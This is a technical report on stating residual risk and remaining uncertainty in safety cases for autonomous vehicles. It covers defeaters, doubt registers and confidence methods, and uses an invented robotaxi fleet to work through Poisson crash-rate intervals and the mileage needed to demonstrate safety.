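# Reporting remaining uncertainty in safety cases for deployed autonomous systems

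## What a safety case claims and what it leaves uncertain

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write them, and more recently so do developers of driverless cars. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, gives almost the same definition but adds that the case must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) quotes the UL 4600 definition in setting out the approach of the robotaxi company Waymo.

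Every safety case has a claim, some evidence, and an argument that connects them. For example, the claim might be that a robotaxi fleet injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do in the same city, and the evidence might be crash records and mileage logs. The argument is everything a reader must accept for those records to support the claim: that the records are complete, that next year's driving will resemble last year's, and that the figure for human drivers counts the same sort of crash. Inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation look for "the trail from safety claims through arguments to evidence", according to the regulator's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). Most of the uncertainty is in the argument, which is also the easiest part to leave unwritten.

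A system can count as safe enough while still carrying some risk, and its safety case has to show how much. The standards that Favarò and colleagues draw on define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the top-level claim of Waymo's safety case is the "absence of unreasonable risk". British operators must instead keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than the benefit it brings, as *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) explains.

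### Where the practice comes from

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. A fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, and to a licensing scheme that required operators to produce a safety case. Chemical plants followed after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people on the site in 1974 and a disaster at Seveso in Italy two years later prompted a European directive. From 1984, British manufacturers had to write safety reports on their major hazards. Wilkinson, a regulator, tells this history in *Safety Cases* (2002) and remarks that the offshore oil and gas industry came to safety cases "relatively late".

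Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore installations after the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea exploded on 6 July 1988, killing 167 men. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) reproduces the first, that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. New installations were not to operate until the regulator had accepted their safety cases, according to the statement to Parliament in Hansard (1990). The resulting regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain. Rail regulations followed in 1994, as the government privatised the railways, and the Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of its procurement in 1996.

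All these regimes expect the operator to work out what safety requires. Wilkinson contrasts two factory rules. A 1965 rule forbade anyone to use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. A 1961 rule required employers to fence every dangerous part of a machine and left them to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. Safety cases extend the second approach to a whole installation. The operator identifies the hazards, decides on the controls and explains why they suffice, and an independent regulator challenges the explanation. This suits new technology, where no rule-writer yet knows enough to prescribe the controls, but it means the argument is written by a party that wants it accepted.

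In September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan, and the fire killed all 14 people aboard. Contractors had recently completed a safety case that concluded the aircraft was safe. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), by the judge who led the inquiry, reports that 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been closed off or properly mitigated when the document was signed off at a PowerPoint session. Haddon-Cave wanted the name changed to "Risk Case". He also endorsed advice from engineers at the University of York that the author should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe, and should mark where work remains. To show that risks are controlled, an author has to list them and say which are still open.

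It is uncertain whether safety cases make systems safer. Sujan and colleagues reviewed six industries and found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries had adopted safety cases because writing the reasoning down seemed plainly better. Civil aviation does not require safety cases for certifying aircraft, and its accident record is excellent. Five years later, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, still found very little serious research on the question, though they add that hardly any safety activity has been empirically shown to work, because the effect is so hard to measure. The existence of a safety case is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe. Its value to a reader depends on how much of the reasoning it shows, including the weak points.

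### Why autonomous systems are hard to argue for

In traditional car safety engineering, engineers list the ways a component can fail, trace the consequences and design them out. But a driverless car can hurt someone even when every part works, because it misinterpreted the scene or chose the wrong action. The University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world* gives the example of a system that Volvo began testing in Australia in 2017. Its Swedish designers had trained it to recognise large animals such as deer and elk and to predict their paths, but it did not work properly with kangaroos.

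Nobody can list every situation an autonomous system may meet. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) describes a gap between what people intend a system to do and what engineers manage to specify. It traces the gap partly to an unpredictable environment and partly to handing over decisions that a human driver would make with an understanding of the context. It is easy to specify that a car must stop at a red light, but much harder to specify everything it should do when a police officer is waving it through. Under ISO 21448, the automotive standard for this class of problem, developers search for the conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour and then argue that few enough undiscovered ones remain. Burton and McDermid point out that the standard gives no guidance on how to set a number for "few enough".

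The second difficulty is that engineers train part of the system's behaviour from data instead of writing it. The resulting models can have so many interacting parameters that no inspector can follow how an input leads to an output. A small change in the input can also greatly change the output. But *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) warns against blaming every problem on learning. Hand-written software would also meet unforeseen situations on the open road. Explaining the neural network better would therefore not help a safety case cover situations the developers left out, such as encounters with kangaroos.

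Simon Burton writes in the University of York post that a developer that cannot find a convincing argument for the whole operating domain should narrow the domain until it can. The operating domain (standards call it the operational design domain) is the set of places, roads, weather, speeds and tasks in which the system is meant to work. For an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer on someone's behalf, it would be the tasks and tools that the developer permits. Burton's advice is sound, but the difficulty returns when the operator wants to widen the domain again.

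### Residual risk and remaining uncertainty

A robotaxi fleet with one injury crash in 1 million miles and another with 100 in 100 million miles have the same estimated rate of one injury crash per million miles. A safety case that gave only this estimate would omit how much more uncertain the first fleet's rate is.

The first fleet's estimate is much less certain than the second's. One more crash would have doubled it, and one fewer would have reduced it to zero. In the second fleet, one crash more or less would hardly change the estimate. The difference comes from exposure, which is the amount of operation over which failures are counted, measured here in miles driven.

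Residual risk is the chance and severity of harm that remain after all safety measures are in place. Remaining uncertainty is what is still unknown about that risk. The first fleet may be the safer of the two or far more dangerous, and its record is too short to tell. Confidence is how strongly the evidence supports a particular claim about a fleet, and it can be stated as a probability or as a reasoned judgement. For example, the second fleet's record very strongly supports the claim that its rate is below two injury crashes per million miles, but gives only about 50% confidence that the rate is below one.

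Reporting residual risk and remaining uncertainty separately seems clearly worthwhile, because they are reduced in different ways. A developer lowers residual risk by changing the vehicle or where it drives, and lowers remaining uncertainty by learning more, which may leave the vehicle unchanged. Burton and McDermid separate the two for roughly this reason. They want operators to keep residual risk at a tolerable level despite the uncertainties while working to reduce those uncertainties. Readers cannot tell from a single combined figure whether to ask for better brakes or for more data. Nolte and colleagues instead treat uncertainty about a safety claim as a form of residual risk, in line with a general standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. This view has some merit, because unknown hazards also injure people, and a board that has to decide today must accept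 them along with the known ones.

Uncertainty also comes in two kinds, which engineers call aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance variation. Even if someone knew the second fleet's true crash rate exactly, the number of crashes would still vary from year to year, because it depends on events such as whether a cyclist happens to slip just as a car comes by. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about a question that has a definite answer, such as whether the cameras can pick out a dark coat in heavy rain. In a short record with only a few crashes, chance variation is one reason the true rate is unknown, so the first kind of uncertainty contributes to the second. More miles reduce the uncertainty about the rate.

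Driving more miles does not reduce every kind of uncertainty, however. Burton and McDermid distinguish uncertainty that can be expressed as a probability distribution from uncertainty that can only be described as a scenario, without statistics. There are also unknowns that nobody has thought to ask about. An honest safety case will therefore express some uncertainty in numbers and some in words, and a margin of error around the crash rate covers only the numerical part.

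### Three sources of uncertainty

Coverage is how much of the operating domain, and of the hazards in it, the evidence has sampled. The kangaroo case is a failure of coverage. The Swedish data were sound for deer and elk but included no kangaroos, which account for 90% of collisions between animals and vehicles in Australia.

Data quality is whether the records are complete, accurate and detailed enough to support the claim. Suppose a passenger in a robotaxi crash tells the company she is fine, then sees a doctor about her neck the next morning. Unless someone follows up, the company will record the crash as harmless, and its data will omit an injury that occurred in its own fleet.

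A metric is valid if the measured quantity represents the safety that the author claims. A vision system may detect pedestrians in 99 of every 100 camera images. If the misses are scattered single images, the car detects the person again a fraction of a second later, and the misses have little effect. If the misses are all of the same person, crouching behind a parked van, the car may hit him. The score is the same in both cases, even with flawless data. Nolte and colleagues report that researchers still lack an established way to connect the performance scores of AI models to the safety of the whole vehicle.

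Driving more miles on the same streets improves coverage a little, because rare events eventually turn up, but it hardly helps with the other two. A safety argument can therefore be weak even when the mileage is large. Safety engineers call the resulting gaps in knowledge "assurance deficits" and specific reasons why a claim might be wrong "defeaters".

### Who relies on the document

The first reader of a safety case is the operator. Sujan and colleagues report that Lord Cullen thought a safety case should above all assure the people running the system that they had been thorough, and that satisfying the regulator was secondary. In a robotaxi company, those people are the internal safety board that decides whether the cars go out. Where the law gives the regulator a say, the regulator has to find the weak points in an argument about a system it knows less well than the author does. An insurer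 must price miles that nobody has driven yet, so the amount of uncertainty in the risk estimate can matter as much as the estimate itself.

The public relies on the document in a different sense, because other road users bear the risk without having agreed to it. Most of them will never see it, because safety cases are usually confidential. Favarò and colleagues write that Waymo published its method partly to foster understanding among safety professionals and the general public, but they describe the publication as "a methods paper, not a results paper", and it does not include the safety case itself.

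### The example fleet

Operators of real fleets publish only some of the figures a reader would want, so the worked example throughout this report is an invented robotaxi fleet. The human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers used for comparison, is also invented.

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Driverless miles so far | 20 million, all on the streets of one city |
| Injury crashes | 12 |
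| Further crash records with injury status unknown | 5 |
| Deaths | None |
| Driving at night in rain | 0.4 million of the 20 million miles, with 1 of the 12 injury crashes |
| Freeway miles | None |
| Human benchmark for injuries | 2.0 police-recorded injury crashes per million miles |
| Human benchmark for deaths | 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles |
| Operator's plan for next year | 200 million miles, freeways included |

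The awkward entries are deliberate. Five crash records lack the one fact needed for the injury count, and the plan includes a type of road the fleet has never driven on.

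## Writing down the claim and the doubts about it

The operator of the example fleet wants to claim that the fleet is safe. No crash record could prove or disprove that, because the claim leaves open what counts as harm, how much of it is tolerable and where the cars will drive. When Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote template arguments for autonomous systems for Dstl, a British defence laboratory, they found claims such as "the system is adequately safe" too vague for evidence to support or refute directly, and had to break them down into narrower ones.

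### Narrowing the claim

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) starts from the claim that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use" and defines each loose term by reference to a document. The pump is the device in the design document, as shipped to wholesalers. Routine use means any use that the user's guide and the treatment guidelines allow. "Adequately safe" means that the manufacturer has reduced the risk from every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. At this stage, Hawkins treats the claim as a proposal for the rest of the safety case to test.

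A claim about a robotaxi fleet has five parts to pin down.

| Part | Wording for the example fleet | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Injury crashes of the kind police record | The human benchmark counts these |
| Threshold | Fewer than 2.0 per million miles | This is the human benchmark |
| Operating domain | Streets of the present city, day and night, rain included, no freeways | The fleet has no freeway miles |
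| Software version | The release in service on the date of the safety case | A new release may drive differently |
| Period | The next twelve months | The prediction needs an end date |

The full claim is that over the next twelve months, on the streets of its present city, the fleet will have fewer than 2.0 police-recorded injury crashes per million miles while running the current software release. The fleet's record of twelve injury crashes in 20 million miles is some evidence for this, since that rate of 0.6 per million is less than a third of the threshold. Deaths need a separate claim, and the evidence for it is much weaker. The fleet has had no deaths, but at the benchmark rate human drivers would have had only about 0.24 over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would probably also have had none.

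The operator plans to drive 200 million miles next year, partly on freeways, which the narrowed claim does not cover. A board that approved the whole plan based on this claim would be approving the freeway miles without any argument that they are safe. An author could also narrow the claim until it was true but useless, for example by covering only dry Sunday mornings.

The scope of the claim can also fail to match what happens in practice. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a hospital that uses an insulin pump in an unplanned way, which may invalidate an argument about routine use. Similarly, a robotaxi that takes a wrong turn onto a freeway is outside the claim. The safety case therefore also needs evidence that the cars stay inside their operating domain.

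### Asking what could make each step fail

Inferring the claim from the fleet's record requires four assumptions: the crash reports give the right count, the mileage is right, next year's crash rate will resemble the past rate, and the fleet's count and the human benchmark cover the same kind of crash. For each assumption, the author should write down what could make it false before moving on to the next.

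A defeater is a specific reason to doubt an argument. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) sorts defeaters by what they attack, using the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater is a reason the conclusion is false, such as that Tweety might be a penguin. An undermining defeater is a reason the evidence is wrong, such as that Tweety might be a bat. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence, though correct, does not support the conclusion, such as that Tweety might be a chick too young to fly.

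The example fleet could face all of these. A run of injury crashes next month could rebut the claim. The five crash records with unknown injury status undermine the count of 12. If many of the 20 million miles were driven on earlier software releases, the mileage may be accurate but describe a different system, which undercuts the step from last year to next year. Undercutting defeaters seem the easiest to overlook, because checking the figures will not reveal them.

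In current practice, people other than the authors usually raise challenges to the safety argument, and only at the end. Hawkins wants the authors to raise them first, at every level of the argument, while the engineers can still change the design. He advises them to raise only doubts that could really threaten the argument, and accepts that they will find none at some levels.

His own list for the pump has five challenges. Someone might modify the pump after it leaves the factory, but he rejects this challenge because tests show that the pump is tamper-proof. The design document might not match the pump as built, which calls for an argument about how engineers wrote and checked the document. Staff might use the pump in unplanned ways, so he adds training and audits. The hazard list might be incomplete, so he asks how the engineers compiled it and gives users a way to report new hazards.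 Finally, the hazard list omitted allergic reactions to the materials, which experience with infusion pumps had revealed, so he had to add a new branch to the argument.

Some of these answers are only promises when the author writes them. Audit reports, for example, cannot exist until hospitals are using the pump. A safety case for a growing fleet will contain many such promises, and the author should mark them so that readers do not mistake them for evidence.

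### Ways of recording doubts

Hawkins and colleagues put the doubts in a separate "confidence argument", which explains why anyone should believe the safety argument. The safety argument itself deals only with hazards and how the system controls them. They introduced the split because cases that mixed the two tended to be long and rambling, with material included "just in case", and reviewers easily missed the weak points.

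For each assertion in the safety argument, the author writes a piece of the confidence argument that gives reasons to believe the assertion, identifies the assurance deficits (the gaps in knowledge that prevent complete confidence) and explains why any that remain are tolerable. An assertion may be that some claims support another, that a piece of context such as a hazard list is appropriate, or that a piece of evidence is good enough.

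To decide whether a deficit is tolerable, it helps to ask how likely it is that closing the gap would turn up evidence against the claim, and how much that evidence would weaken the rest of the argument. For example, a word processor might have corrupted the pump's design document. Nobody has reported such faults in the program, and tests on the finished pump would reveal the error, so this deficit is tolerable. If a deficit is not tolerable, the developer could change the design, restrict how people use the pump, add an independent source of evidence or test more thoroughly.

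This method takes a lot of work, and Hawkins and colleagues concede that a large safety case may have too many assertions to cover. They would then give priority to those that matter most for reducing risk. They also recommend checking whether separate lines of argument share a deficit. In the example fleet, unreported passenger injuries would weaken both the injury count and a study of crash severity, though the two might look like independent support.

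Eliminative argumentation, the approach of Goodenough and colleagues, focuses on doubts. They hold that a successful test means nothing until someone says which doubt it removes. Their example is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence includes logs in which no user made an error, but there may have been too few trials, or the users or their working conditions may have been unusual. They treat the first doubt as settled and leave the other two open. Over the whole claim they count six doubts and eliminate four, which they write as 4|6 and read as "four out of six".

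They insist that 4|6 is not a fraction. The count has little to do with the probability that the claim is true, and an author could raise it to 94|96 by inventing and dismissing 90 trivial doubts. The important question is whether the two remaining doubts are serious enough to deserve more work.

Assurance 2.0, a method from Robin Bloomfield, John Rushby and others, keeps the positive argument and attaches defeaters, or specific doubts, to it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) judge confidence by the argument's logic, probability, how well the argument survives challenge, and the risks that remain. They aim for confidence strong enough that no overlooked or unresolved doubt could overturn it.

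Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe how each doubt is handled. A doubt may begin as a vague note that something is wrong. Until someone investigates it, the safety-case software treats the affected claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. The investigation may refute the doubt. If it confirms the doubt, the developers must change the argument and perhaps the system, unless they judge the flaw insignificant and accept it openly as a "residual risk".

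This rule is attractive because it requires someone to make a decision about every doubt. The name "residual risk" is less helpful, because an accepted doubt may be a gap in knowledge that poses an unknown amount of risk. It would be clearer to call it a residual doubt and to state who accepted it and why.

### How uncertainty reaches the argument

Whoever writes a safety case also needs to know where to look for doubts. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, trace them back to the environment the car drives in. City traffic is too complicated for anyone to model completely. Sensors capture it imperfectly, and engineers train and test the software on a limited, sometimes mislabelled sample of what the sensors capture. The trained model adds errors of its own. A claim that the failure rate is low therefore depends on assumptions from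 every earlier stage.

Burton and Herd describe the result as a gap between the estimated failure rate and the actual one. A simple estimate divides the number of failures by the number of samples, which gives every sample equal weight, but the actual rate depends on how often each situation occurs on the road.

The same problem affects the example fleet. Its injury rate was 2.5 per million miles at night in rain (one crash in 0.4 million miles) and 0.56 per million in all other driving (11 crashes in 19.6 million). Wet nights made up 2% of the miles. If they made up 10% next year and both rates stayed the same, the overall rate would rise from 0.60 to about 0.76, even though the cars had not changed. The wet-night rate is very unreliable because it is based on one crash, but the overall rate still depends on the mix of driving as well as on the software.

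Some of the uncertainty is about what terms mean. For a system that detects pedestrians, Burton and Herd list an incomplete understanding of what counts as a pedestrian. More test images might not fix this, because the engineers who choose and label them may miss the same cases. Burton and Herd suggest requiring the car to detect every obstacle, human or not, and placing tighter limits on where it operates. For each doubt they give the claim, the problem, its severity and possible remedies, which is most of what a practical register of doubts needs.

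### One entry in a doubt register

A doubt register is a table with an entry for each doubt, including who must deal with it. The example fleet's headline claim is about an average, so it could be true even if the cars were dangerous on wet nights. The author should therefore add a supporting claim about wet nights and record the doubt against it in the register.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim affected | At night in rain, the fleet has fewer than 2.0 injury crashes per million miles |
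| Reason for doubt | The fleet has driven only 0.4 million miles in these conditions, and its cameras may miss people in the dark and wet |
| Evidence that the doubt is justified | One injury crash in 0.4 million miles, or 2.5 per million |
| Evidence that it is not | Even at the 0.56 per million of the fleet's other driving, there was about a one-in-five chance of at least one injury crash |
| Effect if true | The headline claim could still hold, but the operator would have to fix the problem or keep the cars in on wet nights |
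| Owner | The manager of wet-weather testing, by name |
| What would resolve it | A review of the crash, then 2 million more miles on wet nights: expect about 5 injury crashes at the higher rate and about 1 at the lower |
| Status | Open, with a decision due before the fleet expands |

A board can see from the entry what the operator knows and what would settle whether the cars are dangerous on wet nights. The author does not have to decide that here. If wet nights kept their 2% share, the planned 200 million miles would include the extra 2 million within about six months, but the public would bear the risk in the meantime. It would be better to review the crash first and then collect some of the miles with trained drivers at the wheel, even though those miles would be weaker evidence about driverless cars.

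The threshold in the entry is also open to challenge. The figure of 2.0 covers human driving in all conditions, and people probably crash more often on wet nights. A fairer benchmark might make the fleet look better. The author should record this as another doubt instead of quietly raising the threshold.

Hawkins would keep a record of doubts even after the authors have dealt with them, so that readers can see the authors looked for problems. Because the full history soon becomes overwhelming, he suggests putting it in a separate view that readers can open when they want it.

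### Putting one number on confidence

A board reviewing 40 doubts may well ask how confident it should be overall. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate this, mostly using Bayesian networks or Dempster-Shafer theory.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables. The analyst enters probabilities for the evidence at the bottom and a rule for how each claim depends on those below it, and software calculates the probability of the top claim. In one version, the analyst grades confidence in each source from very low to very high, and each higher claim gets a weighted average of the grades beneath it. For example, confidence that a computation is correct might be the average of confidence in its specification and in a proof that the software meets that specification. This rule is odd because a perfect proof gives no support to the claim if the specification is certainly wrong,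 yet the average still falls somewhere in the middle.

Dempster-Shafer methods separate a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim. Some of them divide confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, use a related system called subjective logic. With r observations in favour of a claim and s against it, they calculate:

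- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no observations, uncertainty is 1. With 49 observations for the claim and 49 against it, belief and disbelief are both 0.49 and uncertainty is 0.02. A single probability might be 50% in both cases, so a reader could not tell whether evidence was missing or evenly balanced.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such techniques for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or its relatives, and one used a weighted average. Each technique's inventors had usually supported it with a worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then looked for similar cases in which the same technique gave an implausible answer,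 and found them for nine of the twelve. They concluded that the techniques needed further validation before anyone recommended them as part of the basis for fielding a critical system.

One bad result does not show that a technique is usually wrong, and the technique could still do better on average than the alternatives. But as Graydon and Holloway point out, showing that it does would take controlled experiments or historical studies. Until someone does them, a precise-looking figure may do harm by leading a board to stop asking questions.

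Researchers who still quantify uncertainty have tied the arithmetic more closely to the argument. Herd and colleagues begin with a formula and build the argument around it. Their example is software that recognises construction signs on a highway. They ask how likely the camera is to be working in the conditions the engineers assumed, and how well the system performs in and outside those conditions. Suppose the assumptions hold 95% of the time, and the system is safe 98% of the time when they hold and 50% when they do not. The overall probability that the system is safe is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.50, or about 96%. Herd and colleagues do the equivalent calculation with belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and take the lower end of a range as their result, so that limited evidence lowers the score.

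This improves on averaging because the calculation follows the logic of the claim. However, some inputs are still judgements, and no formula can reveal a condition that everyone forgot. Burton and Herd had themselves conceded a year earlier that such methods need reliable confidence values to start from, and they recommended combining quantitative evidence with qualitative argument.

BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, has tried both approaches. It used Bayesian networks in its safety cases between 2010 and 2016, and its auditors accepted them. For its 2018 certification it turned to eliminative argumentation, which it thinks made the case "more honest". This is the company's account of its own product. The methods that record doubts in words have little validation either, and Hawkins leaves testing his own method on more complex examples to future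 work. The advantage of these methods is that a reader can see each doubt and argue with it.

It therefore seems best to put numbers on the parts backed by counts, such as the fleet's crash rate, and leave the rest in words. Methods such as conservative Bayesian inference can turn the fleet's record into a cautious statement of confidence. Multiplying that confidence by a guess at how closely freeways resemble city streets would only make the guess harder to spot.

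### How doubts disappear

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In Hawkins's summary, she argues that they encourage confirmation bias, because an author who sets out to show that a system is safe looks for supporting evidence and tends to ignore the rest. The temptation to ignore evidence against safety is stronger if work on the safety case starts after the engineers have finished the design, when a serious doubt means delay and expensive changes. Some organisations also treat the safety case as paperwork, so it has no influence on the system.

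The Nimrod safety case had these faults. The Nimrod Review, Haddon-Cave's 2009 report on the crash in Afghanistan, found that the people who prepared the safety case assumed the aircraft was already safe. The review called the document "riddled with errors" and found that it "missed the key dangers". Haddon-Cave concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if they had prepared it with proper skill, care and attention. A long record without a disaster makes their assumption tempting, and the operator of the example fleet could make it too after 20 million miles without a death.

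Doubts can also disappear without anyone intending to mislead. An author who suspects that some injuries went unreported may write down complete reporting as an assumption. In Assurance 2.0, the software treats a designated assumption as true and no longer lets an accepted doubt block the argument. Authors have to justify both, but a case can look finished even though nobody has learned anything new. A reviewer should therefore read the assumptions and accepted doubts early.

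A reviewer should also be suspicious of a register with no open doubts, no named owners or no evidence against any claim. Some doubts may have been answered well, but the closed entries should then show the answers, and an independent assessor can ask to see them. A quicker check for the example fleet is whether the register mentions freeways. It is incomplete if it doesn't, because the operator has never driven on a freeway and plans to start next year.

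## Working out how much the failure record can show

The example fleet had 12 injury crashes in 20 million miles, or 0.60 per million miles. Even if its records were perfect, its true rate could differ from this, because the count depends partly on chance. An author can calculate how large the difference could plausibly be, and a reviewer can check the calculation in a minute.

### The range around a crash rate

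The usual tool is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a steady average rate. If m is the expected number of crashes (the rate multiplied by the miles), the probability of exactly k crashes is:

- m^k × e^(−m) / k!

A 95% interval contains the rates at which the observed count of 12 injury crashes would not be surprising. If the fleet's true rate implied an average of 21.0 crashes in 20 million miles, it would have 12 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If the rate implied an average of 6.2 crashes, it would have 12 or more only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both averages by 20 million miles gives an interval of 0.31 to 1.05 injury crashes per million miles.

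At the human benchmark of 2.0, the fleet would have had 40 crashes on average, and the chance of 12 or fewer would have been about one in five million. If the records are perfect, the injury rate is 48% to 84% below the benchmark. This is strong evidence for the injury claim, at least for the kind of driving the fleet has already done.

The 95% means that if analysts calculated intervals this way for many fleets, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate for their fleet. It is not the probability that this fleet's rate lies between 0.31 and 1.05. That probability would also depend on how plausible each rate was before the fleet drove any miles.

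| Record of the example fleet | Observed rate | 95% range | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 injury crashes in 20 million miles | 0.60 per million | 0.31 to 1.05 per million | 2.0 per million |
| 1 injury crash in 0.4 million miles at night in rain | 2.5 per million | 0.06 to 13.9 per million | 2.0 per million, all conditions |
| No deaths in 20 million miles | 0 | Up to 15 per 100 million (one-sided) | 1.2 per 100 million |
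| No freeway miles | None | None | None stated |

The range for wet nights is so wide that the cars could be much safer than human drivers in those conditions or several times more dangerous.

### No deaths in 20 million miles

When a fleet has had no deaths, its record can only set an upper limit on its death rate. If the expected number of deaths is m, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m), which falls to 5% when m is about 3. So a fleet that has driven n miles without a death has a death rate below 3/n per mile, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% allowance for error is for true rates above it.

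For the example fleet, 3 divided by 20 million is 15 deaths per 100 million miles, or 12.5 times the human benchmark. Few people would believe the rate is that high when the fleet has had only 12 injury crashes. But their disbelief would come from the injury record and what they know about the cars, because the absence of deaths cannot rule out a rate that high.

The fleet would need about 250 million miles without a death to bring the upper bound down to the human rate of 1.2. The operator's plan for next year would take the total to 220 million, which would fall short even if nobody died and freeway miles counted the same as city miles.

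The operator can't count on a clean record either. Suppose the fleet's true death rate is 0.4 per 100 million miles, a third of the benchmark. The operator would expect one death in 250 million miles, with a 63% chance of at least one. After one death, the fleet would need about 395 million miles in total to support the same claim. An operator whose fleet is much safer than human drivers could easily need years to prove it.

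### Kalra and Paddock's estimate

The best-known version of this argument is *Driving to safety*, in which Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the American research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. They used the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and a rate of 77 reported injuries over the same distance.

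| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The mileage in the last row gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. For deaths, a 50% chance would require about 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock found that the requirement would rise to 215 billion miles if the vehicles were only 5% better than human drivers. The example fleet gets a clear result on injuries from 20 million miles because its observed rate is 70% below the benchmark, and large differences are easier to detect.

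Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and need other kinds of evidence too. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A larger fleet would take less time but would still have to cover the same distance. They were asking what developers could show before releasing the cars to consumers. A commercial fleet can collect the miles much faster, but only after that release.

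According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), RAND's model and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This approximation sets the range at the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root. For the example fleet's 12 crashes, it gives 0.26 to 0.94 per million miles, and the upper end is too low. For zero deaths, it gives a range of zero width, which wrongly implies that the true death rate is certain to be zero.

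Kalra and Paddock calculated the 275 million miles without the shortcut, so the objection doesn't affect that figure. They also restricted the shortcut to cases with more than about 30 expected failures. Using an exact Poisson interval instead raises the requirement from 5 billion miles to about 6.4 billion, which strengthens their conclusion.

A smaller problem is that the example benchmark counts deaths. One crash can kill several people, so the blog Driverless Future argues that the failure rate should count fatal crashes instead. In the figures it uses, 32,166 fatal crashes killed 35,091 people. If the same ratio held for the benchmark, 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles would correspond to 1.1 fatal crashes, and the fleet would need about 272 million death-free miles instead of 250 million.

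Kalra and Paddock also treated the human rate as exactly known, which they admit makes their results optimistic. One year's figures are only an estimate, many injuries go unreported, and human driving changes over time; the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from ISO 21448 that handles this uncertainty cautiously. To set a target for an emergency braking system, the engineers take a high estimate of the miles people drive and a low estimate of their rear-end collisions, and may add a safety factor. This makes the target stricter than the best estimate of human performance.

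### Adding what the assessor already knows

The rule of three uses only the number of miles and deaths. An assessor may also have simulation results, or proof that a simple backup system stops the car when the main software fails. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the road record. The assessor starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible death rate based on what is known before seeing the road record, and then updates it with the record.

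Nobody can justify a complete prior. An assessor might defend the statement "I am 90% confident that the rate meets our target" but not a full curve showing how the probability is spread over possible rates. Software will accept a convenient curve anyway, but when the fleet has had few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the curve's shape.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which doesn't require choosing a single prior curve. The assessor supplies a target rate, the confidence that the fleet already meets it, and the claim to be tested. The result is the lowest confidence in the claim, after the road test, that any prior consistent with that initial confidence would give.

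For the example fleet, suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before looking at the road record, that the death rate is at most 0.4 per 100 million miles. The claim is that it is at most 1.2, the human benchmark. The worst-case prior puts all the probability on two rates:

- 90% on exactly 0.4, the highest rate that meets the target. A death-free record is less likely here than at any lower rate.
- 10% just above 1.2, the lowest rate that breaks the claim. A death-free record is more likely here than at any higher rate.

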